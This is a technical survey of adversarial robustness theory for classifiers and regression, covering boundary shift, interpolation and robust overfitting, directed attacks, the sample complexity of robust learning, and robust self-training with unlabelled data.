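
Here ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the densities of the two classes, each weighted by how common the class is. The unit vector ν points out of the class-1 region at x. The κᵢ measure how sharply the boundary curves there. When ε = 0, the condition reduces to equal weighted densities.

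The condition compares inputs a distance ε inside the boundary with inputs ε outside it, the farthest the adversary can reach. The products adjust for curvature. If class 1 occupies a disc, the circle ε outside the boundary is longer than the one ε inside, so at equal densities the adversary can reach more class-0 inputs than class-1 inputs. Curvature alone therefore moves the boundary inwards, to where class 1 is more common.

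Morris and colleagues measure how far the boundary moves by the largest distance from a point in either classifier's class-1 region to the other's class-1 region, within a bounded part of the input space. This distance is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. They give examples showing that neither rate can be improved in general. The theorem requires the difference between the two densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which rules out wide regions where the classes are almost equally likely.

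An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input coordinates. This expression is 0.68 when ε = 0.01 and d = 10, so the bound did not rule out a large shift in the boundary even against a very weak adversary. The exponent of ε in the new bounds does not depend on d, although the constant typically grows with d.

Standard error increases by less than the boundary moves. Near the most accurate boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so an input that changes sides there adds little to the expected error. If the densities vary smoothly, moving the boundary by a small distance t raises the standard error in proportion to t². The bounds on movement then imply an increase of at most order ε² for smooth boundaries and order ε for boundaries with corners.

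The theorem gives the same bounds on movement for finite samples, with high probability, once n is large enough. With more than two coordinates, the required number of training points is roughly 1/ε^(2d) for a smooth boundary and 1/ε^(3d/2) for one with corners, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a sample of this size, almost every ball of radius ε² (or ε^(3/2) with corners) contains a training point. Morris and colleagues expect about 1/ε^d points to be enough in the smooth case, and attribute the difference to a technical step in their proof.

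More data beyond that point does not tighten the bound, since the bound for unlimited data is also proportional to ε or √ε. The theorem therefore bounds the accuracy loss that remains with unlimited data and gives a sample size at which sampling error no longer dominates. It does not describe how the accuracy loss changes below that size, where the Gaussian gap rises and falls.

Image classifiers are trained on far fewer than 1/ε^(2d) examples. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 colour values, so with ε = 8/255 this number has more than 9,000 digits. The finite-sample theorem also assumes that both classes have a positive density throughout the region of possible inputs, so that any input could belong to either class. But Yang and colleagues found that pictures from different classes lie well apart in image datasets.

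## Fitting every training point: cases in which robust error itself rises

In most of the examples so far, adversarial training on a small sample made a model more robust, even when it reduced its accuracy on unaltered inputs. But too little data can also raise the robust error, either because the model fits its training points too closely or because adversarial training makes it discard the most useful information.

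### A perfect fit to noise-free data

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression without label noise. Each input x has p independent standard normal coordinates, and its label is xᵀθ*, where θ* has length 1. The adversary can move x by up to ε in Euclidean distance, but only perpendicular to θ*, so its perturbations are consistent.

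They compare the minimum-norm interpolant with ridge regression, which minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + λ‖θ‖²

As λ approaches 0, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, while a larger λ leaves some error on the training points. Neither ridge regression nor minimum-norm interpolation trains on perturbed inputs. Training on consistent perturbations would reveal the direction of θ* and recover it exactly. Training against an unrestricted Euclidean adversary would instead shrink the parameters, much as ridge regression does.

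Let A be the error in the estimate along θ*, and B the length of the part of the estimate perpendicular to θ*. The adversary can exploit only B:

Std = A² + B²

Rob = Std + ε²B² + 2√(2/π) · εB · √Std

With fewer training points than parameters, the interpolant has A = 1 − δ and B² = δ(1 − δ), where δ = n/p. The theorem of Donhauser and colleagues gives the corresponding limits for ridge regression as n and p grow together. Without noise, and with c = p/n, it reduces to

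A = [√((1 − c + λ)² + 4cλ) − (1 − c + λ)] / (2c)

A² + B² = A − λ · dA/dλ

For c > 1, a small penalty raises the standard error only in proportion to λ², but lowers B in proportion to λ. So for every positive radius, some amount of regularisation reduces the robust error. The next table gives values from these formulas for ε = 0.4, with λ chosen to minimise the robust error.

| Samples per parameter (δ) | Interpolant: standard error, robust error | Best ridge: standard error, robust error |
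|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.77 | 0.52, 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.75, 1.02 | 0.82, 0.96 |
| 0.125 | 0.88, 1.09 | 0.97, 1.00 |

At δ = 0.25, the best penalty cuts B² from 0.19 to 0.05 and raises A² from 0.56 to 0.77. The standard error weights these two changes equally, so it rises, but the robust error gives more weight to B.

The improvements are modest, about 3% to 8%. A model that always predicts zero has a robust error of 1, which is lower than the interpolant's at δ = 0.25. At δ = 0.125, the best ridge model is close to predicting zero. In simulations with 1,000 training points, Donhauser and colleagues measured errors close to the theoretical curves.

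### Adversarially trained classifiers

The same paper does use adversarial training for classification, and there regularisation lowers both errors. The label is the sign of the first input coordinate, and the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε. The training objective is the adversarial logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting mistakes, plus λ‖θ‖².

When there are many more coordinates than training points, a linear classifier can classify every training point correctly even under attack. As λ approaches 0, training then converges to the robust max-margin classifier, which maximizes the distance from the decision boundary to the closest perturbed training point.

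Donhauser and colleagues derive the limits of the standard and robust errors using the theorem that Javanmard and colleagues applied to regression. The limiting standard error is φ/π, where φ is the angle between the trained and true weights. The robust error also depends on the sum of the absolute weights relative to their Euclidean length, as it does for an ℓ∞ adversary in regression. The formulas contain quantities that must be found numerically, so Donhauser and colleagues show the benefit of regularisation with computed curves rather than a general inequality.

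In simulations with 1,000 training points, 8,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, standard and robust error both rose substantially when the penalty weight λ was reduced far below the level needed to fit every perturbed training point. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect.

Noisy labels do not appear to explain this. An unrestricted adversary with ε = 0.1 can push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, which in effect gives them wrong labels. But when Donhauser and colleagues allowed only consistent perturbations in training, which do not cross that boundary, the robust error was similar and regularisation still helped.

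They conjecture that the max-margin rule spreads weight over too many coordinates. The true classifier uses one coordinate. Among 1,000 training points, the average distance from its boundary is about 0.8, but the closest point is typically about 0.001 away. The max-margin rule maximises the smallest distance, so it selects a classifier that uses thousands of irrelevant coordinates to move the closest point further away. With a larger λ, the objective depends more on the average distance, which favours the true classifier. In their simulations, classifiers with more concentrated weights had lower robust error, which supports this explanation.

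Flipping some training labels lowered the robust error of the unregularised classifier because it made a perfect robust fit impossible. A well-chosen ridge penalty lowered the error more, and Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding wrong labels.

### Every interpolating estimator, when labels are noisy

The true parameters fit noise-free data perfectly and are perfectly robust, so the harm in these examples arises because the training method selects a different interpolating model. With noisy labels, every interpolating model can be vulnerable. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove this without assuming a linear model or a particular training method.

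The inputs lie in [0, 1]ᵈ, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and the labels are y = f*(x) + ξ, where ξ is normal noise with standard deviation σ. The unknown function f* has smoothness β. For β up to 1, moving an input by t changes f* by at most a constant times t^β. Larger β also restricts the derivatives. The adversary moves a test input by up to ε, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction at the moved input and the true value at the original input.

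Peng and Yang study the minimax error, which is the lowest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee over all functions f* of the given smoothness. Without a requirement to interpolate, it has the order

ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The first term remains with unlimited data because the adversary can move an input to a point where f* has a different value. The second is the usual error from learning from n points.

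Now require the estimator to come within a tolerance τ of every training label. This adds a third term, the average over x of

E[ max over training points i within ε of x of (|ξᵢ| − τ)₊² ]

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. To see where the term comes from, suppose that f* is zero everywhere and τ = 0. An exact interpolator has to return the noise ξᵢ at training point i. The adversary can therefore move a test input onto whichever nearby training point has the largest noise, however the estimator behaves elsewhere.

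Without an adversary, fitting every training point need not slow the fall in standard error as the sample grows. An estimator can follow a good smooth fit almost everywhere and jump to the observed labels only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points. New inputs rarely fall in these neighbourhoods, but an adversary can move them there.

When τ is at most a fixed multiple of σ, the size of the extra term depends on nεᵈ, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within the adversary's reach.

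| Training points within reach | Extra robust error |
|---|---|
| nεᵈ approaches 0 | In proportion to nεᵈ |
| nεᵈ stays above a positive constant | Does not fall to zero |
| nεᵈ exceeds a large multiple of log n | Grows in proportion to log(nεᵈ) |

In the last case, an interpolating estimator eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero. The extra term becomes negligible if τ is at least a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n), which is about the size of the largest noise value in the sample. Keeping the term negligible therefore requires a fairly loose fit.

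For a fixed ε, more data makes an exact interpolator less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". The largest squared noise among the training points within ε of a test input averages σ² when there is one such point and about 7.7σ² when there are 100.

Their simulations show the same pattern. For one function of a single input, with a radius of 0.1, the robust error of an ordinary local polynomial fit fell from 0.19 to 0.12 as the training set grew from 80 to 300 points, while that of a similar estimator that interpolates rose from 1.23 to 2.25.

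They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the median standard error rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68. The median robust error rose from 1.3 to 3.0, although the 3.0 has a statistical standard error of 1.2. With seven inputs instead of two, the rise in robust error was less pronounced, as the theory would suggest for more spread-out data.

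### Robust overfitting in neural networks

Adversarially trained image classifiers show a related effect, known as robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 8/255. Its robust error on test images rose from 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in learning rate, at epoch 100, to 51.4% at the end of training. Keeping the earlier version of the network alone made ordinary adversarial training as robust as the best methods of the time.

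Rice and colleagues also found double descent in adversarially trained networks, but it did not explain this overfitting. None of the other remedies they tried, including regularisation and data augmentation, worked significantly better than early stopping when used alone.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes this rise in robust error as a central failure mode of adversarial training that early stopping and averaging a network's weights over training only partly alleviate. The rise is more severe for larger perturbations, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that it is comparatively mild at a radius of 2/255.

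There is no agreed explanation for the rise in robust error. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to memorising labels that assign all the probability to one class. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links it to ordinary overfitting, since in both cases a network suddenly becomes highly confident about particular training examples.

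Robust overfitting also differs from the loss of clean accuracy. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) analyses networks that overfit in robust error while keeping high accuracy on unaltered test images. Stopping early can therefore reduce the robust error without removing that loss.

Peng and Yang conclude that networks which nearly interpolate cannot be optimally robust, but their rates hold when the input dimension d is fixed and the number of training samples n grows. If 50,000 images were spread evenly over the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, the expected number within the attack radius of 8/255 of a test image would be less than 10^(−3,600). Real images are much less spread out, but Yang and colleagues found that those with different labels are nearly always more than twice this radius apart. An adversary can therefore rarely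 move a test image onto a training image with a different label, which is the mechanism in the proof, so this mechanism is unlikely to account for much of the robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

The mechanism Donhauser and colleagues describe doesn't require nearby training points. They tested networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 handwritten 1s and 3s, after removing images that other networks had taken a long time to fit. Early stopping still gave noticeably better robust accuracy than training to convergence, so hard or mislabelled images are probably not the whole explanation. Their theory covers only linear models, though.

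### Attacks that remove the useful signal

So far in this section, regularisation has lowered the robust error. Clarysse and colleagues describe a case in which adversarial training gives a higher robust error than standard training. It involves directed attacks, which concentrate on the part of the input that identifies the class. For example, a small black square over part of an animal leaves the animal recognisable but removes some of the information about it.

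In their linear model, the first coordinate of each input is ym, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and m > 0 is the signal strength. The other d − 1 coordinates are normal noise with standard deviation σ, independent of the label. The adversary can change the first coordinate by up to ε, which is less than m and so never flips its sign. A classifier that uses only this sign therefore has zero standard and robust error.

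With fewer training points than noise coordinates, the noise alone can also separate the training labels. Let M be the largest margin it can achieve. Adversarial training with radius ε_train amounts to standard training on points whose signal is m − ε_train instead of m. The max-margin rule then weights the signal and the best noise direction in the ratio

(m − ε_train) : M

A larger training radius therefore shifts weight from the signal to the noise. The theorem gives the robust error against an adversary of radius ε_test as

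Φ( −(m − ε_train)(m − ε_test) / (σM) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This error increases with ε_train, so the most robust choice is not to train on perturbed inputs at all. Setting ε_test = 0 gives the standard error, which also increases.

Sample size and dimension have their effect through M. Clarysse and colleagues prove that, with high probability, M differs from σ√((d − 1)/n) by at most slightly more than σ. When d is several times n, σ√((d − 1)/n − 1) is a closer estimate. The next table uses this closer estimate with d = 1,000, m = 6, σ = 1 and a radius of 4 for both training and testing.

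| Training points | Standard training: standard error, robust error | Adversarial training: standard error, robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2%, 26% | 26%, 41% |
| 10 | below 0.1%, 11% | 11%, 34% |
| 50 | below 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.3%, 18% |
| 200 | below 0.1%, below 0.1% | below 0.1%, 2% |

The gap in robust error is largest at intermediate sample sizes and disappears with enough data. With very few points, standard training also fails to learn the signal well. Separating the labels by noise gives only a small margin when there are many points. Once n is well above 2d, the noise coordinates can almost never separate the labels on their own, so both methods rely on the signal alone and make no mistakes.

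The theorem also covers an adversary that can change any coordinate, as long as the absolute changes add up to at most ε. When the signal is strong enough, the adversary's best attack is still to change only the first coordinate, by the full ε.

### Directed attacks on small image datasets

Clarysse and colleagues tested the prediction on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class. The adversary could place a 2 × 2-pixel black square anywhere in the image. Adversarial training increased the robust error of all four networks.

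| Network | Standard error, standard → adversarial training | Robust error, standard → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 60% → 65% |

Adversarial training made the networks' predictions less sensitive to the mask. For VGG11, the share of images on which a mask could change the prediction fell from 43% to 34%. But the network also made more mistakes on unmasked images, and because those mistakes count towards the robust error, that error rose overall. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training raised the robust error further.

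The differences of two to eight points come from a single random subset of CIFAR-10, so they do not show how much the result varies between samples. On larger subsets, adversarial training gave the lower robust error.

The results were similar for photographs of land and water birds pasted onto new backgrounds, where the adversary could darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. The linear model explains why adversarial training hurts on small samples but not why it helps on larger ones, because in that model it never does better than standard training.

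### Why the remedies differ

Early stopping helps distinguish directed attacks from robust overfitting. With 20 bird photographs and early stopping for both methods, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training. Early stopping narrowed the gap but did not close it, so overfitting late in training explains only part of it. In the linear model, the training perturbations themselves weaken the signal, so a smaller training radius reduces the harm.

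The effect of more data also depends on the setting. In noise-free linear regression, interpolation is harmless once there are at least as many training points as parameters, because the data then determine θ* exactly. More data also removes the harm from directed attacks in the linear model. In noisy nonparametric regression, more data makes exact interpolation more harmful at a fixed radius, and the remedy is to stop requiring a close fit.

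Directed attacks also differ from the small ℓ∞ perturbations common in image experiments, which spread tiny changes over the whole picture. Adversarial training usually works well against those perturbations. Clarysse and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that methods for recovering the lost clean accuracy, including robust self-training, may not work for directed attacks, because these attacks target the features the classifier needs.

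## Robust self-training: how unlabelled data removes the cost in theory

In the staircase example and in minimum-norm regression, adversarial training loses accuracy because the labelled sample is too small. More labelled data would fix this, but labels are expensive, while unlabelled inputs are often cheap. Robust self-training (RST) uses a standardly trained model to label extra inputs, then trains a robust model on all the data. In noise-free linear regression, RST provably gives a robust model whose standard error is no higher than that of the standard model.

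Robust self-training came out of research on a different problem, which is that achieving low robust error can take far more training data than achieving low standard error.

### Why low robust error can take more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is normally distributed with mean yθ* and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ* has length √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of magnitude about 1. The noise σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single coordinate is then weak evidence of the class, but all d together identify it almost perfectly.

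Their learning rule averages the training inputs after multiplying each by its label:

w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The classifier answers with the sign of wᵀx. If the constant in the noise limit is small enough, a single training point gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. Against an ℓ∞ adversary whose radius ε is a small constant, the same rule reaches a robust error of 1% once n is at least a constant times ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better, because the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

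n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d

where c is another constant. The required sample therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

The next table gives approximate errors of the averaging rule for d = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and ε = 0.5, with the coordinates of θ* drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors come from the closed-form expressions for a linear classifier.

| Labelled samples | Standard error | Robust error |
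|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | almost 100% |
| 50 | below 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 75 | below 0.1% | 53% |
| 100 | below 0.1% | 0.8% |

If d rises to 100 million and σ to about 63, one sample still gives a standard error of 0.6%, but reaching a robust error of 1% takes about 830 samples instead of about 100.

The proof of the lower bound shows why a small sample can't be enough for robust classification. After n samples, the learner's best estimate of each coordinate of θ* is a normal variable with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). With three samples in the example, this is 0.086, and the largest of the million estimates is typically about 0.43. Because the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, it can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Given the sample, the two classes then have the same distribution, and any classifier is wrong half of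 the time. A classifier that used the true θ* would have almost no standard or robust error, so the limitation comes entirely from the sample.

The size of the gap depends on the distribution. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues gave every coordinate the value +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to become robust, but if the inputs are first rounded, as in Nakkiran's example, one sample is enough for a robust error of 1% against perturbations smaller than 1. On MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, adding a thresholding layer likewise greatly reduced the number of training images needed for good robust accuracy. It made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

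### Replacing labelled samples with unlabelled ones

Two groups showed in 2019 that most of the extra samples in the Gaussian model need no labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, start from an inequality. A model fails under attack only if it misclassifies the original input or if some allowed perturbation changes its answer, so

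robust error ≤ standard error + probability that a perturbation changes the answer

The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate and reduce it. The first term needs labels, but a model can reach low standard error with few of them.

Their procedure trains the averaging rule on the labelled data, labels the unlabelled inputs with the result, and applies the averaging rule again to those newly labelled inputs. They prove that one labelled sample and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled samples give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. Training with only labelled data requires the same number of samples, up to a constant factor.

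Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove a similar result that allows a much worse first classifier. It may mislabel as many as a third of the unlabelled inputs. If the share of wrong pseudo-labels is e, the second average is approximately

(1 − 2e) θ* + noise

Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the first term without changing its direction, and more unlabelled data reduces the noise. If a fraction e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, self-training therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples as training with correct labels. In the example with a million coordinates, one labelled sample gives e = 0.6%, so about 102 unlabelled samples are as useful as 99 labelled ones. If a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong, it would take about 890.

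Carmon and colleagues also considered unlabelled data in which only a fraction α of the inputs belong to either class and the rest are pure noise. The method then needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and therefore 1/α² times as many unlabelled inputs in total. If half of the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant, the total needed is four times as large.

These theorems concern robust error and do not address the loss of clean accuracy. The averaging rule never trains on perturbed inputs, and in this model more data brings it closer to a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so there is no accuracy loss for the unlabelled data to remove. Both groups also reported that unlabelled images lowered robust error on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

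### The algorithm and its four losses

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues replaced the second round of averaging with robust training and called the method robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled data.
2. Use this model to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled input.
3. Train a new model robustly on the labelled and pseudo-labelled inputs together.

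The standard model generates the pseudo-labels because it is usually more accurate on unaltered inputs than a robust model. If adversarial training had made a robust model less accurate on these inputs, its pseudo-labels would contain more errors, and the final model would be trained on them.

Raghunathan and colleagues write the last step as the minimisation of a weighted sum of four average losses:

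| Inputs | Loss on the input itself | Worst loss over the perturbation set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Distance from the true label | Largest distance from the true label under attack |
| Unlabelled | Distance from the pseudo-label | Largest distance from the pseudo-label under attack |

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the loss on perturbed labelled inputs (upper right), sometimes together with the loss on clean labelled inputs (upper left). Ordinary self-training uses the losses on clean inputs, both labelled and unlabelled (left column), and does not improve robustness. Consistency methods train the model to give the same answer on an unlabelled input and its perturbations, but do not specify what that answer should be.

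The versions in use differ in how they define the worst-case loss. The loss can compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the label, as in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Carmon and colleagues instead add a penalty to the standard loss, based on the largest change that a perturbation can cause in the predicted class probabilities. Uesato and colleagues tried both pseudo-labels fixed in advance, which gives nearly the same algorithm as RST, and targets that the model updates as it trains.

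### Why the standard error cannot rise in linear regression

In noise-free linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues turn three of the four losses into exact constraints. The true parameters θ* fit every label and give the same prediction for an input and its consistent perturbations, so a model can bring these losses to zero:

- The model fits the labelled data, X_std θ = y_std.
- Its prediction does not change when the adversary perturbs a labelled input.
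- Its prediction does not change when the adversary perturbs an unlabelled input.

The pseudo-labels may be wrong, so the model only has to stay as close to them as the constraints allow. Let θ̂₀ be the model that supplies them. With unlimited unlabelled data, the average squared distance from the pseudo-labels is

E[(xᵀθ − xᵀθ̂₀)²] = (θ − θ̂₀)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂₀)

The linear RST estimator θ̂_rst minimises this quantity subject to the constraints. The unlabelled inputs thus supply Σ, which the minimum-norm rule ignores.

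The second theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues makes two claims:

L_std(θ̂_rst) ≤ L_std(θ̂₀) and L_rob(θ̂_rst) = L_std(θ̂_rst)

Their proof of the inequality uses several algebraic expansions, but a geometric argument is shorter. Let S be the set of all parameter vectors that satisfy the constraints. S contains θ*, and it is flat, like a line or a plane, because the constraints are linear equations. If we measure the squared length of a vector u by uᵀΣu, then θ̂_rst is the point of S closest to θ̂₀, or the projection of θ̂₀ onto S.

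The vector from θ̂_rst to θ̂₀ must be perpendicular, in this measure, to every direction within S. Otherwise, a small step along S would bring θ̂_rst closer to θ̂₀. Since θ* and θ̂_rst both lie in S, the vector between them is one of these directions. The three points θ̂₀, θ̂_rst and θ* therefore form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

(θ̂₀ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂₀ − θ*) = (θ̂₀ − θ̂_rst)ᵀΣ(θ̂₀ − θ̂_rst) + (θ̂_rst − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂_rst − θ*)

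The left side is the standard error of θ̂₀, and the last term is the standard error of θ̂_rst. The middle term is the average squared difference between the final predictions and the pseudo-labels. It is never negative, which proves the inequality, and it equals the reduction in standard error.

The claim about robust error follows from the invariance constraints. For any allowed perturbation x′ of x, the predictions x′ᵀθ̂_rst and xᵀθ̂_rst are equal, and so are the true values x′ᵀθ* and xᵀθ*. The adversary therefore cannot change the error at any input.

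In a linear model with p parameters, the constraints are practical to enforce even when the adversary has infinitely many perturbations, because at most p independent perturbation directions determine all the rest. Raghunathan and colleagues find these directions one at a time. They look for a perturbation that changes the current model's prediction, add the matching constraint, solve the problem again, and stop when no such perturbation exists.

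### The three-coordinate example completed

In the earlier example, θ* = (1, 0, 1), the only training point is (0, 0, 1) with label 1, the harmless perturbation is d = (1, 1, −1), and Σ = diag(1, 5, 1). The standard estimator is (0, 0, 1).

The training point fixes the third parameter at 1. Invariance to d requires the first two to add up to the third, so S contains the vectors (1 − t, t, 1) for every t. RST chooses the t that minimises the Σ-weighted distance to the standard estimator:

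(1 − t)² + 5t²

The minimum is at t = 1/6. RST avoids putting weight on the second parameter because an error there is penalized five times as heavily. The next table gives the resulting errors, computed from the formulas.

| Estimator | Parameters | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | about 3.6 |
| Augmented | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| RST | (5/6, 1/6, 1) | 1/6 | 1/6 |

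The squared distance between the standard and RST estimators is 25/36 + 5/36 = 5/6, which equals the drop in standard error from 1 to 1/6.

RST needs both the pseudo-labels and the invariance constraints here. Without the constraints, it would reproduce the standard estimator. With the constraints but no pseudo-labels, the minimum-norm rule would choose from S and return the augmented estimator.

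The theorem guarantees an improvement only over the standard estimator. The true parameter vector has the form (a, 1 − a, 1), but this training set doesn't determine a. The standard error of RST is 6(a − 5/6)², and the standard estimator's is larger by 5/6 for every a. The augmented estimator has a standard error of 6(a − 1/2)², which is lower than RST's when a is below 2/3. If the true parameters are (1/2, 1/2, 1), for example, the augmented estimator's standard error is zero and RST's is 2/3. RST is therefore not always the most accurate robust estimator in this model.

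### RST on the staircase

The staircase example shows the same mechanism on a curve. In the noise-free version, training on the inputs 0 to 4 gave the line y = x, which correctly predicts 9 at x = 9. Adding perturbed copies of those inputs lowered that prediction to about 0.7.

Suppose that a tenth of the inputs on each stair are at i + 0.5 and the rest are at i, and that unlabelled data is unlimited. For a stair that the labelled data has missed, the line gives the pseudo-labels i and i + 0.5. RST has to predict one height for the whole stair, and the best fit is the weighted average, i + 0.05, so it predicts 9.05 at x = 9. On the five labelled stairs, the constraints force the exact height. If the five missed stairs make up 5% of the inputs, the standard error is about 0.0001, compared with 0.025 for the line. RST takes the approximate height of the missed stairs from the line and uses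 the invariance constraints to keep each stair flat.

In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues had already tested RST on the original staircase under less favourable conditions. They used noisy labels and only 1,000 unlabelled points, and they fitted the curve by minimising a penalised loss instead of imposing exact constraints. With ten stairs, 1,000 points include about ten from each rare stair, so the unlabelled data covers the region where adversarial training had to extrapolate.

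RST had about the same standard error as standard training on the same labelled data, so it removed most of the increase in standard error caused by adversarial training. It also had lower robust error than both standard and adversarial training. As in their other simulations, they used test data to choose each method's smoothness penalty.

### Noisy labels

The theorem assumes noiseless training labels. If the labels are noisy, a model that fits every label exactly differs from the true function, so θ* no longer lies in S and the proof fails.

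If the training label in the three-coordinate example is 1 plus noise with variance σ², the standard estimator's error against the true function is 1 + σ², and RST's is 1/6 + 11σ²/6. RST is less accurate than the standard estimator once σ² exceeds 1, because it spreads the noise in the third parameter to the other two.

The geometric proof suggests dropping RST's requirement to fit the labels and keeping only the invariances. The set S then contains θ* again, however noisy the labels are, and the labelled data affect the result only through the pseudo-labels. For any noise, the projection onto this larger set has a standard error no higher than that of the model that supplied the pseudo-labels. The next table shows the expected errors in the example, again computed directly.

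| Noise variance | Standard estimator | RST with an exact fit | RST with invariances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.83 | 1.64 |

Giving up the exact fit is the better choice when there is substantial noise, but without noise it discards reliable information and makes the error about three times as high. The general algorithm's weighted sum of four losses allows compromises between the two versions, which may be why RST handled noisy labels on the staircase.

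### A limited or unrepresentative unlabelled sample

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows Σ exactly, which would require unlimited unlabelled data from the test distribution. With a finite sample, RST uses an estimate of Σ to measure distance. The Pythagoras argument still holds for the estimated distance, so RST is at least as accurate as the standard model on the unlabelled inputs. On new inputs, the guarantee weakens as the error in the estimate grows.

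Suppose the estimate is within 10% of Σ in every direction. The standard error of RST can then exceed that of the standard model by a factor of at most 1.1/0.9, or 22%. For normally distributed inputs with many parameters, such accuracy takes about 420 unlabelled points per parameter. This is a worst-case calculation, and much less can be enough. In the three-coordinate example, the true ratio of the second coordinate's variance to the first's is 5. If the estimated ratio is r and the estimated Σ is diagonal, the standard error of RST is

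6/(1 + r)²

This stays below the standard estimator's error of 1 for every r above about 1.45, so even a poor estimate does no harm.

More unlabelled data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong source. If all the inputs' coordinates vary equally, r = 1 however many inputs there are, and RST produces the augmented estimator with its standard error of 1.5. The full loss of clean accuracy returns because the learner is again measuring distance in a way that doesn't match the test distribution. By contrast, the irrelevant inputs that Carmon and colleagues studied in the Gaussian model slow learning but don't change the direction it converges to.

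### Perturbations that change the label

If the adversary can change the correct output, the invariance constraints exclude the true parameters. Suppose the perturbation in the three-coordinate example is (0, 1, −1), which lowers the true output by 1. The constraints then require the second parameter to equal the third. RST returns (0, 1, 1), which has a standard error of 1 + 5 = 6.

Raghunathan and colleagues don't treat this case, but the geometric argument extends to it. As long as some parameter vector satisfies the constraints,

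L_std(θ̂_rst) ≤ L_std(θ̂₀) + the lowest standard error of any model in S

In the example, the best model in S is (1, 1, 1), with a standard error of 5, so the bound of 1 + 5 is exact. When the label constraints are correct, the added term is the increase in standard error from imposing the wrong invariances on a learner that has all other information. This increase is irreducible, even with unlabelled data. RST removes the part of the loss of clean accuracy that comes from having too few labelled points, leaving at most this increase.

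The bound is of little use for the unrestricted Euclidean adversary in the Gaussian regression problem. Only a model that always predicts zero is invariant to small movements in every direction, so requiring exact invariance would eliminate all the accuracy. An algorithm for that setting has to penalise sensitivity to perturbations instead of forbidding it, and the theorem doesn't cover the penalised version.

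### Other pseudo-labels and other models

Raghunathan and colleagues also assume that the model supplying the pseudo-labels fits the labelled data exactly, but the Pythagoras argument works without this assumption. The starting point θ̂₀ can be any parameter vector, including a ridge regression estimate or one learned from other data, and projecting it onto S can't raise its standard error. The quality of the pseudo-labels still matters, because the guarantee is only that the new model's standard error is no higher than that of the model that produced them.

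The assumption that the model is linear matters more, although for squared error the proof works for any convex set of functions that contains the true one. A set is convex if any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. The functions that a neural network of a fixed size can represent don't usually form such a set. Image classifiers also minimise a different loss, and their training may not find the best solution. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data can remove the trade-off completely outside the linear model.

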